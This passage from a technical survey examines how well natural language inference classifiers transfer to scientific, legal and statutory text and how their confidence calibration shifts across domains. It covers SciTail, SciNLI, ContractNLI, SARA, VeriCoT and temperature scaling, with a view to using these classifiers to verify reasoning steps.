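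In SciTail, five crowdworkers judged whether each web sentence fully supported, partly supported or did not support a hypothesis. Full support was labeled "entails" and no support "neutral". The dataset has no contradiction label because a pilot found hardly any contradictions. One hypothesis is "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes." A sentence about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in a tree's wood entails it. An instruction to push a cut stem into tubing under water is neutral, although it shares many words with the hypothesis.

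The final SciTail dataset has 27,026 pairs. Khot and colleagues left out another 33,792 because the support was only partial or the workers disagreed, but a step verifier cannot skip such cases. Leaving them out also raises the share of entailments from 17% of all the sentences retrieved for the questions to 37% of the pairs in the dataset. If only full support counts as entailment, the example verifier from the earlier discussion of base rates would have a precision of 47% at the 17% rate and 73% at the 37% rate.

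Khot and colleagues write that training on SNLI "did not result in any improvement" on SciTail, but give no figure. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone and found that it did worse on SciTail than always choosing the most common label, so the verbal cues it learned from SNLI do not help on SciTail.

Direct transfer from MultiNLI is better documented. Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSCINLI*, used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more thorough training, and measured macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label:

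$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_1^{(k)}$$

RoBERTa scored 91.2 on SciTail after training on it and 78.2 after training only on MultiNLI, a loss of 13 points. *DocNLI* (2021) reports a similar SciTail accuracy, 78.17%, for a RoBERTa classifier trained on document-length pairs. Without any SciTail training, both classifiers scored higher than ESIM, which reached 70.6% in 2018 after training on SciTail.

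High scores on SciTail do not always reflect inference. In *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions*, Yin, Schütze and Roth (2018) trained a simple network on the premises alone, and it scored 73.4%, higher than ESIM with both sentences. They do not identify the cause. A plausible explanation is that web sentences that fully support a science fact tend to read like a textbook, while unrelated ones are more often instructions or fragments. If so, this difference in style could mislead a step verifier, since language models write fluent textbook prose whether or not it supports the next step.

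SciTail may be better training material than SNLI for some purposes, even though it is less than a twentieth of the size. Yin and colleagues tested their own network on RTE-5, an older entailment test where guessing gives 50%. The network scored 46.0% after training on SNLI and 60.2% after training on SciTail.

Adding explicit knowledge helped SciTail classifiers only slightly, as it had on MedNLI. In *Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions Domain*, Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues (2018) raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.2% by connecting a network to ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. More recently, in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) prompted five small language models on SciTail and two general datasets. When the prompt contained a single worked example, its label significantly affected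 most models' performance, and an entailment example worked best.

### How SciNLI gets its labels

In *SCINLI*, Sadat and Caragea (2022) collected 107,412 sentence pairs from computational linguistics papers. They labeled the 101,412 training pairs by distant supervision, which uses an indirect signal in place of human labels. The signal here was the linking phrase between two sentences. If a sentence began with "Therefore", for example, they paired it with the sentence before, labeled the pair "reasoning" and deleted "Therefore" so that a classifier could not simply look for it.

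The table paraphrases one example of each label.

| Label | Deleted phrase | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | In contrast | Earlier work examines how one word gains and loses senses. | This study examines how several words compete for one meaning. |
| Reasoning | Thus | A corpus of learners' writing has too few corrections per sentence for evaluation. | The researchers made sure that their evaluation data had several. |
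| Entailment | That is | Research could move from splitting words into parts to studying whole sets of word forms. | Researchers could identify sets of related forms instead of relying on parts of words. |
| Neutral | None | Literature on the topic covers many areas, including sign language. | Abstract words can be harder to learn and remember. |

"However" signals contrasting, "As a result" signals reasoning, and "Specifically" and "In other words" signal entailment. The program makes neutral pairs by combining sentences from different places in the same paper.

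Three expert annotators labelled 8,044 candidate pairs for the development and test sets, seeing only the two sentences. Their majority label matched the linking phrase in 86% of cases overall but in only 75% for reasoning. Readers may therefore dispute up to a quarter of the reasoning labels in the unchecked training data. The 4,000 test pairs come only from cases where the majority label matched the phrase, so the test is cleaner than ordinary scientific prose and probably easier.

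The best classifier in the original experiments, built on the language model XLNet, had a macro F1 of 78.18. RoBERTa scored 78.06 and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, scored 77.53. The differences among these three were not statistically significant, but all three beat ordinary BERT, which scored 75.19. Reasoning was the hardest label for all four. When given only the second sentence, SciBERT scored 58.2, compared with 25 for guessing. Deleting the linking phrase therefore does not remove every clue to the label.

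### Discourse relations and valid steps

A linking phrase shows how the writer meant two sentences to fit together, but not whether the argument is valid. Here is an invented example: "The confidence interval for the hazard ratio includes 1. Therefore, the drug has no effect." This inference is a well-known fallacy, because the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. SciNLI's method would still label the pair "reasoning", and a careful annotator could agree, since the label's definition only requires the first sentence to present a reason for the second.

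SciNLI has no label for an unsound argument. A classifier trained on it learns to tell reasoning from contrast, restatement and unrelated text, but is never trained to tell sound inferences from unsound ones, which is what a step verifier has to do.

SciNLI's entailment label also covers pairs in which one sentence generalises, specifies or restates the other, in either direction, whereas SNLI's runs only from premise to hypothesis. Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, give an example from psychology. The first sentence links an eating disorder in parents to their children's emotional development. The second says that a diagnosis in both parents had a direct effect on infants' emotional problems. The pair is labelled entailment because the second sentence is more specific. Under SNLI's rules the pair would probably be neutral,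 and a verifier that accepted the second sentence on the basis of the first would be inferring a cause from an association.

An SNLI classifier cannot be scored directly on SciNLI because the two datasets use different labels. It has no output for "reasoning", which makes up a quarter of the SciNLI test set, so its accuracy could not exceed 75%. SNLI's "contradiction" is also much narrower than SciNLI's "contrasting", which includes comparisons between studies that are both correct.

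To compare the datasets, Sadat and Caragea reduced the labels to two in their 2024 experiments, keeping "entailment" and changing every other label to "not entailment". The table shows RoBERTa's macro F1 when trained on the dataset in each row and tested on the dataset in each column.

| Trained on | SciNLI | MSciNLI | SciTail | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciNLI | 86.0 | 81.4 | 51.6 | 53.6 |
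| MSciNLI | 83.2 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 58.7 |
| SciTail | 48.6 | 48.9 | 91.2 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 45.4 | 47.6 | 78.2 | 91.3 |

The MultiNLI classifier's macro F1 of 45.4 on SciNLI is no better than guessing, since a quarter of the pairs are labelled entailment and tossing a coin would score about 47. Lack of scientific knowledge is a poor explanation for the low score, because training on SciTail's science sentences raised it by only 3 points. SciTail and MultiNLI transfer to each other far better than either does to SciNLI, even though SciTail covers science and MultiNLI covers general prose.

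The meaning of the labels probably accounts for much of this gap, though the text differs too. About 55% of the words in a SciTail hypothesis also appear in its premise, compared with 30% in SciNLI, so a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment would struggle. Under the merged labels, a "therefore" sentence counts as "not entailment" even when it follows from the sentence before it. Counting reasoning as entailment instead would reward a classifier for accepting fallacies, so neither mapping makes SciNLI a test of valid inference.

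### From one field of computer science to another

MSciNLI can be used to study a change of field while the labels stay the same. It contains 132,320 pairs from papers on hardware, networks, software engineering and security, and from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Sadat and Caragea used the same linking phrases as in SciNLI and again had annotators check the test set. RoBERTa trained on all five fields together reached a macro F1 of 77.21.

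They then trained a separate RoBERTa classifier on each field and tested it on all the others. They trained a sixth classifier on an equally large sample of SciNLI's computational linguistics papers. In the table, rows show the training field and columns show the test field. Scores are in bold where the two fields match.

| Trained on | Hardware | Networks | Software | Security | NeurIPS | Linguistics |
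|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | **74.9** | 73.1 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Networks | 75.0 | **73.3** | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Software | 73.6 | 71.3 | **74.4** | 73.2 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Security | 72.7 | 70.9 | 74.1 | **74.5** | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| NeurIPS | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.6 | **76.0** | 74.2 |
| Linguistics | 74.3 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 75.0 | **75.3** |

Classifiers trained on another field scored an average of 1.5 points lower than those trained on the test field, and never more than 2.9 points lower. Each score is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.5 points, so many individual differences may be noise. The overall pattern is more reliable, because the classifier trained on the test field did best in five of the six columns.

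Losses were slightly larger between fields with different vocabularies. The average loss was 1.1 points among hardware, networks, software and security papers, which use very similar words, and 1.8 points when NeurIPS or computational linguistics was involved.

The losses may be so small because the task requires limited specialist knowledge. On a sample of the test set, annotators with a background in the relevant field scored about 89, and those with no background in any of the five fields still scored about 80. Much of the task is recognising how academic writers connect sentences, which varies little between fields such as hardware and security.

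Sadat and Caragea also compared training on one field with training on a mixture:

| Training data | Pairs | Hardware | Networks | Software | Security | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test field only | 25,464 | 74.9 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| Mixture of all five | 25,460 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| All data from all five | 127,320 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 77.7 | 78.0 |

The smaller mixture recovered almost all of the loss, coming within 0.2 points of the field-specific classifiers on average, although only a fifth of its training pairs came from the test field. Using all the data added another 2.7 points, more than classifiers usually lost when tested on a different field. Both mixtures include training pairs from the test field, so this comparison provides little evidence about performance on a field that is missing from the training data.

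### Psychology, engineering and public health

MisMatched measures how well classifiers transfer beyond computer science. Shaik and colleagues collected 2,700 pairs, 900 each from psychology, engineering and public health. They provided no training set, so classifiers had to be trained on SciNLI, MSciNLI or both. The table compares each classifier's macro F1 on MisMatched and on the test set that matches its training data.

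| Training data | SciBERT, matching test | SciBERT, MisMatched | RoBERTa, matching test | RoBERTa, MisMatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciNLI | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| MSciNLI | 76.7 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Both | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 78.1 |

RoBERTa's score fell by 2.8 points when it was trained on SciNLI alone, but by only 0.7 when it was trained on both datasets. SciBERT's score fell little with either training set, probably because it was pretrained on papers from many sciences. However, these drops compare scores on different test sets, and MisMatched may be easier or harder than the others. Measuring how much in-domain training would help requires a classifier trained on, for example, psychology papers. The test was also not fully out-of-domain, because Shaik and colleagues used 300 labelled MisMatched pairs to decide when to stop training.

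The study's main result is SciBERT's score of 78.17 with both training sets, but two of its other experiments scored higher. In one, SciBERT labelled pairs of neighbouring sentences that had no linking phrase, taken from papers in the new fields. A new SciBERT model trained on the high-confidence labels and then on the original data scored 79.66, so unlabelled text from a new field can help a little.

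In the other experiment, Shaik and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, Meta's open language model, on SciNLI. It scored 83.83 on SciNLI and 82.87 on MisMatched. Without fine-tuning, the same model family scored only 46.2 on MisMatched when given four SciNLI examples in its prompt. The model cannot have learned much about public health or engineering from SciNLI's computational linguistics papers, so most of the gain must come from learning what the four labels mean. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, much stronger models that have since been superseded, reached only about 63 with four examples.

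Even with only small losses between fields, SciBERT would be risky as a step verifier. On MisMatched, it labeled 101 of the 600 neutral pairs as entailment or reasoning. At that rate, a developer who accepted every step with either label would accept about one in six of the steps that have no connection to the sentence before them.

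## Contracts and statutes: ContractNLI and legal reasoning

SciNLI pairs adjacent sentences, but in a legal document the sentence that decides a question may be pages away from the one that seems to answer it. ContractNLI, a dataset of confidentiality agreements, and SARA, a set of tax-law cases, both have this difficulty. People wrote the texts and statements in both datasets. The evidence on machine-written legal reasoning comes from VeriCoT, which translates a language model's steps into formal logic and was tested on SARA.

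### Seventeen statements about 607 agreements

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which one party promises to keep another's information secret. Each premise is a whole agreement. The hypotheses are the same 17 statements for every agreement, such as that the recipient may share some of the information with its employees, or that some obligations continue after the agreement ends. The labels are entailment, contradiction and "not mentioned", which corresponds to neutral.

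For the first two labels, a system must also identify its evidence, the sentences or list items that justify the label. An average agreement contains 78 sentences and list items and about 2,250 tokens, and 86% of the agreements are longer than the 512 tokens BERT can process at once.

Paralegals reviewed ContractNLI's 17 statements, but a computational linguistics researcher assigned the labels with help from two crowdworkers. The labels therefore reflect how a careful reader with guidelines understood each agreement, which may differ from a lawyer's opinion. Of the 2,091 pairs in the test set, 46% are labelled as entailment, 43% as not mentioned and 11% as contradiction.

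Koreeda and Manning's own system, Span NLI BERT, cuts each agreement into overlapping windows. In every window it estimates the three label probabilities and, for each sentence or list item, the probability that it is evidence. The probability of a label for the whole agreement is then a weighted average over the windows:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\hat{y}_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the label's probability in window $m$, and $w_m$ is the average evidence probability in that window. In trial runs with the larger version of BERT, average accuracy was 80% with the weights and 45% without them, presumably because most windows contain nothing relevant to a given statement.

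| System | Accuracy | Contradiction F1 | Entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each statement | 67.4% | 8.3 | 42.8 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 73.3% | 19.7 | 64.1 |
| Span NLI BERT, base size | 83.8% | 28.7 | 76.5 |
| Span NLI BERT, large size | 87.5% | 35.7 | 83.4 |
| Same design with DeBERTa, first trained on CUAD | 89.2% | 40.5 | 85.9 |

The contradiction scores on ContractNLI look worse than they are, because Koreeda and Manning calculated F1 for each statement and then averaged over statements, some of which have few contradictions. Even so, the best system was much weaker on contradictions than on entailments. CUAD is another contract dataset, used for finding clauses on a given topic.

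The high accuracy also depends on the fixed statements. When Koreeda and Manning replaced the text of each statement with an arbitrary symbol, the large BERT version still reached 84.9%, 2.6 points lower than with the original text. The model had largely learned to answer 17 separate questions about non-disclosure agreements. A step verifier can't rely on this, because nearly every step in a chain of reasoning is a statement it has never seen.

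### A prohibition and its exception

Contracts often lay down a general rule and then take something back. Here is an invented example:

- **Clause 3:** The recipient shall not disclose confidential information to any person.
- **Clause 9:** Clause 3 does not apply to disclosure to the recipient's employees.

Suppose a language model reviewing the contract writes, "The recipient may not show the information to its employees." This follows from clause 3 alone, because employees are people. A classifier trained on single sentences should accept it, and would be right by the standards of its training, even though the statement is wrong about the contract.

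A verifier that checks the step against each clause separately can still accept a wrong step. Suppose the classifier gives clause 3 an entailment score of 0.95 and clause 9 a contradiction score of 0.90. A verifier that uses the highest score accepts the step. Both clause-level judgements are reasonable, but combining them this way ignores the fact that clause 9 overrides clause 3. This kind of reasoning is called defeasible, because a conclusion that follows from one part of the text can fail once the reader adds another. Training on SNLI does little to prepare a classifier for it, since each premise is a single caption.

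Koreeda and Manning found exceptions within one sentence or list item in 12% of pairs, and exceptions elsewhere in the agreement in 7%. They then measured the large BERT version's accuracy on pairs where the correct label was the less common one for that statement. Accuracy fell from 77% to 40% with an exception in the same sentence, and from 72% to zero with a distant one. The percentages imply at most about ten such pairs with a nearby exception and five with a distant one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. On pairs with the more common label, accuracy stayed at 90% or above. This pattern would fit a classifier that often defaults to the more common label.

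Distance between related passages did less harm on its own. Scattered evidence made it harder to find every relevant passage, but a larger overlap between text windows mostly fixed this. Cross-references to defined terms, such as a definition of "Representatives" that includes outside advisers, did not noticeably lower accuracy.

### Direct transfer from general sentences

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, tested classifiers on ContractNLI without training them on contracts. They trained T5, a Google language model, on MultiNLI alone for one classifier and on five general datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, for another.

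In one experiment, the classifier received only the sentences that the annotators had marked as evidence. In the other, it scored every sentence in the agreement separately and kept the strongest scores, much like the verifier in the clause example. A variant called reranking joined the five sentences with the highest entailment scores and the five with the highest contradiction scores into one premise, and ran the classifier again.

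| Training data | Evidence given: contradiction / entailment F1 | Whole agreement: contradiction / entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 61.6 / 88.2 | 26.1 / 55.1 |
| Five general datasets | 66.1 / 90.4 | 25.7 / 57.3 |
| Five general datasets, with reranking | – | 40.4 / 65.2 |
| ContractNLI | 81.5 / 97.1 | 51.2 / 69.1 |
| Five general datasets and ContractNLI | 81.3 / 97.8 | 52.1 / 75.4 |

When given the relevant clauses, the MultiNLI classifier handled contract language fairly well, but its scores were far lower on whole agreements. Part of that gap comes from the label "not mentioned", which only the whole-agreement experiment includes. The comparison still suggests that legal wording was a smaller obstacle than finding and combining the right clauses.

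Reranking raised the contradiction score by almost 15 points without new training. It puts a rule and its exception in the same premise, where the classifier can at least compare them. Schuster and colleagues did not report results for exceptions separately, so the gain may also have other causes. The practical lesson for a step verifier is to retrieve evidence against a step as well as for it.

### What legal training adds

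In-domain fine-tuning helped. Adding ContractNLI to the five general datasets raised the average of the two F1 scores from 78.2 to 89.5 when the classifier was given the evidence, and from 41.5 to 63.7 on whole agreements without reranking. Adding the general datasets to a classifier already trained on contracts raised the average by only 0.2 points with the evidence given and 3.6 points on whole agreements.

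Training on unlabelled legal text had mixed effects in Koreeda and Manning's experiments. A base-size BERT trained from scratch on court decisions scored 83.1%, slightly below ordinary BERT's 83.8%. Further training on non-disclosure agreements raised the base version to 86.4% but left the large one unchanged at 87.5%.

These experiments don't show whether a classifier fine-tuned on ContractNLI also works on leases or employment contracts. Koreeda and Manning used only one type of agreement, excluded those between employers and employees, and expected practitioners to build a similar dataset for each new type. Performance fell only slightly when symbols replaced the statements, which is a reason to doubt such transfer, since a new type of contract would also bring new statements. Training on CUAD before ContractNLI added 0.7 points of accuracy and 4.5 points of contradiction F1 to the DeBERTa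 version, which is weak evidence of transfer in the opposite direction.

*LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) separately tests the shift from general text to law, using court opinions. Its premises are opinions cited in later cases, and its hypotheses come from the short bracketed remarks American judges use to summarise the opinions they cite. A program created contradictions by adding or removing a negation, and neutral pairs by attaching the remark to a different case. In a sample of long premises, the automatic labels matched 89% of the labels that two human readers had agreed on.

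Seven classifiers trained on a general collection that includes SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 34% and 50% on the full opinions, where guessing gives 33%. After training on LawngNLI, they scored between 69% and 79%. Without that training, replacing the opinions with the pages the judge had cited raised scores only a little, to between 37% and 55%. By contrast, results on ContractNLI were good when the evidence was given, though the cited pages are still long, with a median of about 700 tokens.

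Bruno and Roth got their best results by training on the five paragraphs that best matched the words of the hypothesis. BART then reached 87.5%, or 86.8% if first trained on general NLI data, so sequential transfer again added almost nothing once there was plenty of in-domain data. The best model trained on the shorter excerpts reached 82.5% on full opinions, so training on short passages did not fully prepare a classifier for long ones, even within the same cases.

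### Prompted language models on contracts

Large language models can read an entire agreement at once, but those tested without contract training are still less accurate than fine-tuned classifiers. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten openly available models on ContractNLI. The best in the main comparison, Google's Gemma-4 26B, reached 81.2% accuracy, or 82.7% when asked for a fixed answer format with its extended reasoning mode off. Their retrained Span NLI BERT reached 86.9%. Gemma was better at finding contradictions, with an F1 of 44.3 compared with 34.1.

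Other tests from 2026 gave similar or lower figures. Prompted models scored between 70.5% and 72.9% in *HARDEN* (2026), while the best of nine in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reached 77.5%. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, turns ContractNLI into yes-or-no questions about short excerpts, so models do not have to find the right clause and their scores are not comparable.

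*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning adds to a current model. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 80.8% without contract training. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, scored 74.7% before training and 89.6% after training on 7,191 labels alone, about the same as the 89.2% DeBERTa reached in 2021. Guessing from the statement without reading the agreement gives 65.9%.

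Most of Qwen's gain came from better recognition of "not mentioned" pairs, in which the agreement does not address the hypothesis. Qwen classified 59% of these pairs correctly before fine-tuning and 89.5% afterwards. Because they make up 43% of the test set, this improvement accounts for about 13 of the 15 points gained. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have trained Qwen to draw the line between supported and unaddressed hypotheses where the annotators did. Most errors on MedNLI came from the same distinction.

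A model can choose the correct label without citing good evidence for it. Nayakanti and colleagues compared the passages each model cited with those the annotators had marked. GPT-5.2 and the untrained Qwen both had an F1 of 49.3, although GPT-5.2 was six points more accurate on the labels. Training on labels alone raised Qwen's evidence F1 to 56.4. This result comes from a single training run, but a reviewer who needs to check a model's citations has good reason to test them separately from its labels.

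Performance on one kind of legal document also poorly predicts which model will do best on another. Baratov and colleagues tested the same models on questions about wills from two American states. Qwen-3.6 35B did best, although Gemma had beaten it on contracts. On the Tennessee wills, even Qwen did worse than an older fine-tuned RoBERTa system.

### Tax statutes and SARA

Statutes contain exceptions too, and a single case may depend on several of them. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, which consists of nine simplified sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases, the question is whether a provision applies to the people described, and in the other 100, it is how much tax someone owes.

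Fifty of the subsections contain an exception or a substitution. One, for example, replaces $600 with $750 in two earlier paragraphs if the person is neither married nor a surviving spouse. A reasoning step that applies the $600 rule to such a person would match the wording of an earlier paragraph but give the wrong amount.

BERT learned almost nothing from SARA's 176 training cases. Given the relevant provision, it scored between 49% and 53% on the 100 test cases, where guessing gives 50%. Its highest score, 55%, came from a version without the statute in its input. Holzenberger and colleagues also tested a BERT further trained on court decisions. It predicted the words of the SARA cases much better but scored only 48% to 49% when given the statute, so unfamiliar vocabulary was probably not the main problem. A program with hand-written rules answered every case correctly.

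These results provide little evidence about transfer from SNLI or MultiNLI, because Holzenberger and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on either. The small training set could also explain BERT's failure, and *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) attributes most of the failure to it. Larger language models have since done much better. In the VeriCoT experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) answered 80.0% of the SARA questions correctly.

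### VeriCoT and machine-written legal steps

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, checked the reasoning behind those answers with a theorem-proving program instead of an entailment classifier. For each step, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula, $F_i$.
2. A solver called Z3 tests whether the formulas accepted so far contradict $F_i$ or already entail it.
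3. If they do neither, the language model proposes a missing premise from the question, the source document or common knowledge. The solver then tests whether $F_i$ follows with that premise added.

A chain passes only if every step does. In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005 and the step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The birth year alone doesn't entail this, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report "at most 15" as a contradiction. But the premise sets only an upper limit, so strictly that claim would be unsupported, the logical counterpart of neutral.

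On SARA, 15.2% of the chains passed. Of these, 87.0% had the right final answer, compared with 80.0% of all chains. This implies that about 79% of the failing chains also had the right answer, so failing the check was weak evidence of a wrong answer. Even if all 376 SARA cases were used, only about 57 chains passed, too few to be confident that the eight-point gap between passing and failing chains is real.

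Two older solver-based methods passed fewer chains (6.8% and 4.8%), but 92% and 94% of those, respectively, had correct answers. VeriCoT's main advantage on tax law was therefore that it could verify more reasoning. After the language model revised its chains using the list of errors, the pass rate rose to 25.2% and overall accuracy rose slightly to 81.4%. Of the chains that passed, 85.5% had the right answer.

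Formal logic does not remove the problem of exceptions. A model might translate clause 3 of the invented contract in either of these ways:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Person}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{MayTell}(x)\bigr)$$

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Person}(x) \wedge \neg\text{Employee}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{MayTell}(x)\bigr)$$

The solver can correctly prove from the first formula that the recipient may not tell its employees, but only the second formula takes clause 9 into account. VeriCoT looks for premises that support a step, so it may miss a clause that defeats the step. An optional check asks a language model whether each premise comes from the source, but clause 3 would pass that check. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises, and that either translation may be wrong.

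They also judged VeriCoT by final answers, without human labels for individual steps, so its 87.0% is not the share of accepted steps that were valid. None of these legal studies compared an SNLI- or MultiNLI-trained classifier with human labels on machine-written legal steps, so they do not measure how often an ordinary entailment classifier would accept a step like the one about employees. Testing this would require chains in which lawyers had marked the steps that overlook an exception. The nearest alternative is a process reward model, which learns to score each step of a solution. VersaPRM does this for law questions, among other subjects.

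## Confidence scores outside the training domain: from SNLI to MultiNLI

When a step verifier becomes less accurate in a new domain, the harm depends on whether its confidence scores fall too. If they do, doubtful steps drop below the threshold and a person can check them. Otherwise, the verifier accepts more bad steps than its user expects. For entailment classifiers, the main measurements of how confidence changes across domains use human-written sentences from SNLI and MultiNLI. Most of the recent measurements on machine-written reasoning are of larger generative models.

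### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from perfect calibration, where predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. For an entailment classifier, confidence usually means the highest of the three label probabilities. The calculation sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

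$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The table gives a worked example with 100 invented predictions, all of which fall into three bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
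| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A model can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell good steps from bad ones. If 85% of steps are valid, a program that gives every step a score of 0.85 has an ECE of zero but is useless as a verifier. Errors can also cancel within a bin. A classifier that is overconfident about entailment and underconfident about contradiction may have a low ECE, yet a verifier that uses only its entailment probability will accept too many steps. Developers of step verifiers should also calculate ECE for the entailment probability alone, by comparing it with the share of steps that are valid.

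### The 2020 experiment

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained four classifiers on SNLI and tested them on both SNLI and MultiNLI. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that accuracy and calibration can change separately. Each figure is an average of five training runs, and expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points.

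| Classifier | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MultiNLI | ECE, SNLI | ECE, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.6% | 57.1% | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| ESIM | 88.3% | 60.9% | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| BERT | 90.0% | 73.5% | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Decomposable Attention, a small network from 2016, was the best calibrated of the four models on SNLI, so good calibration in the training domain did not indicate good calibration outside it.

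RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 12 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, but its ECE rose by less than 2 points, so its average confidence must have fallen too. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which means that RoBERTa's average confidence was at least 89.3% on SNLI and at most 82.4% on MultiNLI.

Calibration on MultiNLI varies widely between training runs. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 3.2 points for RoBERTa's ECE, almost as large as the average. With five runs, that is too much variation to be sure that RoBERTa's ECE rose at all. BERT's rise is clearer, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A developer who trains one RoBERTa classifier and measures its calibration only on SNLI could end up with one that is well or poorly calibrated on other text.

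Desai and Durrett also tested two other changes of domain. In one, the models learned to recognise paraphrases among questions from the website Quora and then judged pairs of tweets. In the other, they learned to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. They trained on a dataset called SWAG and took the test on HellaSWAG, a harder version whose wrong options exploit the weaknesses of language models. The results for RoBERTa were:

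| Change of domain | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MultiNLI | 91.2% → 78.8% | 1.9 → 3.6 |
| Quora to Twitter | 91.1% → 86.7% | 2.3 → 9.6 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | 82.5% → 41.7% | 1.8 → 11.9 |

On tweets, RoBERTa lost only a third as much accuracy as on MultiNLI, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high. On HellaSWAG, accuracy and ECE both got much worse. These results show that a small rise in ECE after one change of domain is little help in predicting the ECE after another, and that loss of accuracy is an unreliable substitute for measuring calibration. They do not predict the ECE of an entailment classifier on trial reports or contracts, because neither the tweet task nor HellaSWAG is NLI.

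### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides the raw scores by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step:

$$p_E = \frac{e^{z_E/T}}{e^{z_E/T} + e^{z_N/T} + e^{z_C/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the three probabilities closer together. Raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give an entailment probability of 0.79 at $T = 1$, 0.72 at $T = 1.25$ and 0.52 at $T = 2.8$. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy does too. But a verifier with a threshold of 0.7 would accept this step at the first two temperatures and reject it at the third. Developers choose the temperature whose probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples.

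Label smoothing changes the training itself. Normally the classifier learns to give all the probability to the human label. Desai and Durrett instead set the target for an NLI pair to 0.9 for that label and 0.05 for each of the other two, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows the ECE after each treatment. The temperatures came from the original domains, SNLI and SWAG.

| Classifier and treatment | SNLI | MultiNLI | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
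|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| BERT, temperature scaling | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| BERT, label smoothing | 7.1 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, none | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| RoBERTa, temperature scaling | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 6.4 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 2.1 |

Temperature scaling roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on MultiNLI but barely changed it on HellaSWAG, because a temperature fitted on the training domain works only if the new domain needs a similar one. The best temperatures for SNLI were 1.20 with BERT and 1.16 with RoBERTa, close to the 1.41 and 1.25 for MultiNLI. The best temperature for SWAG was about 1, while those for HellaSWAG were 3.61 and 2.77. A developer can't tell whether the two domains need similar temperatures without labels from the new one.

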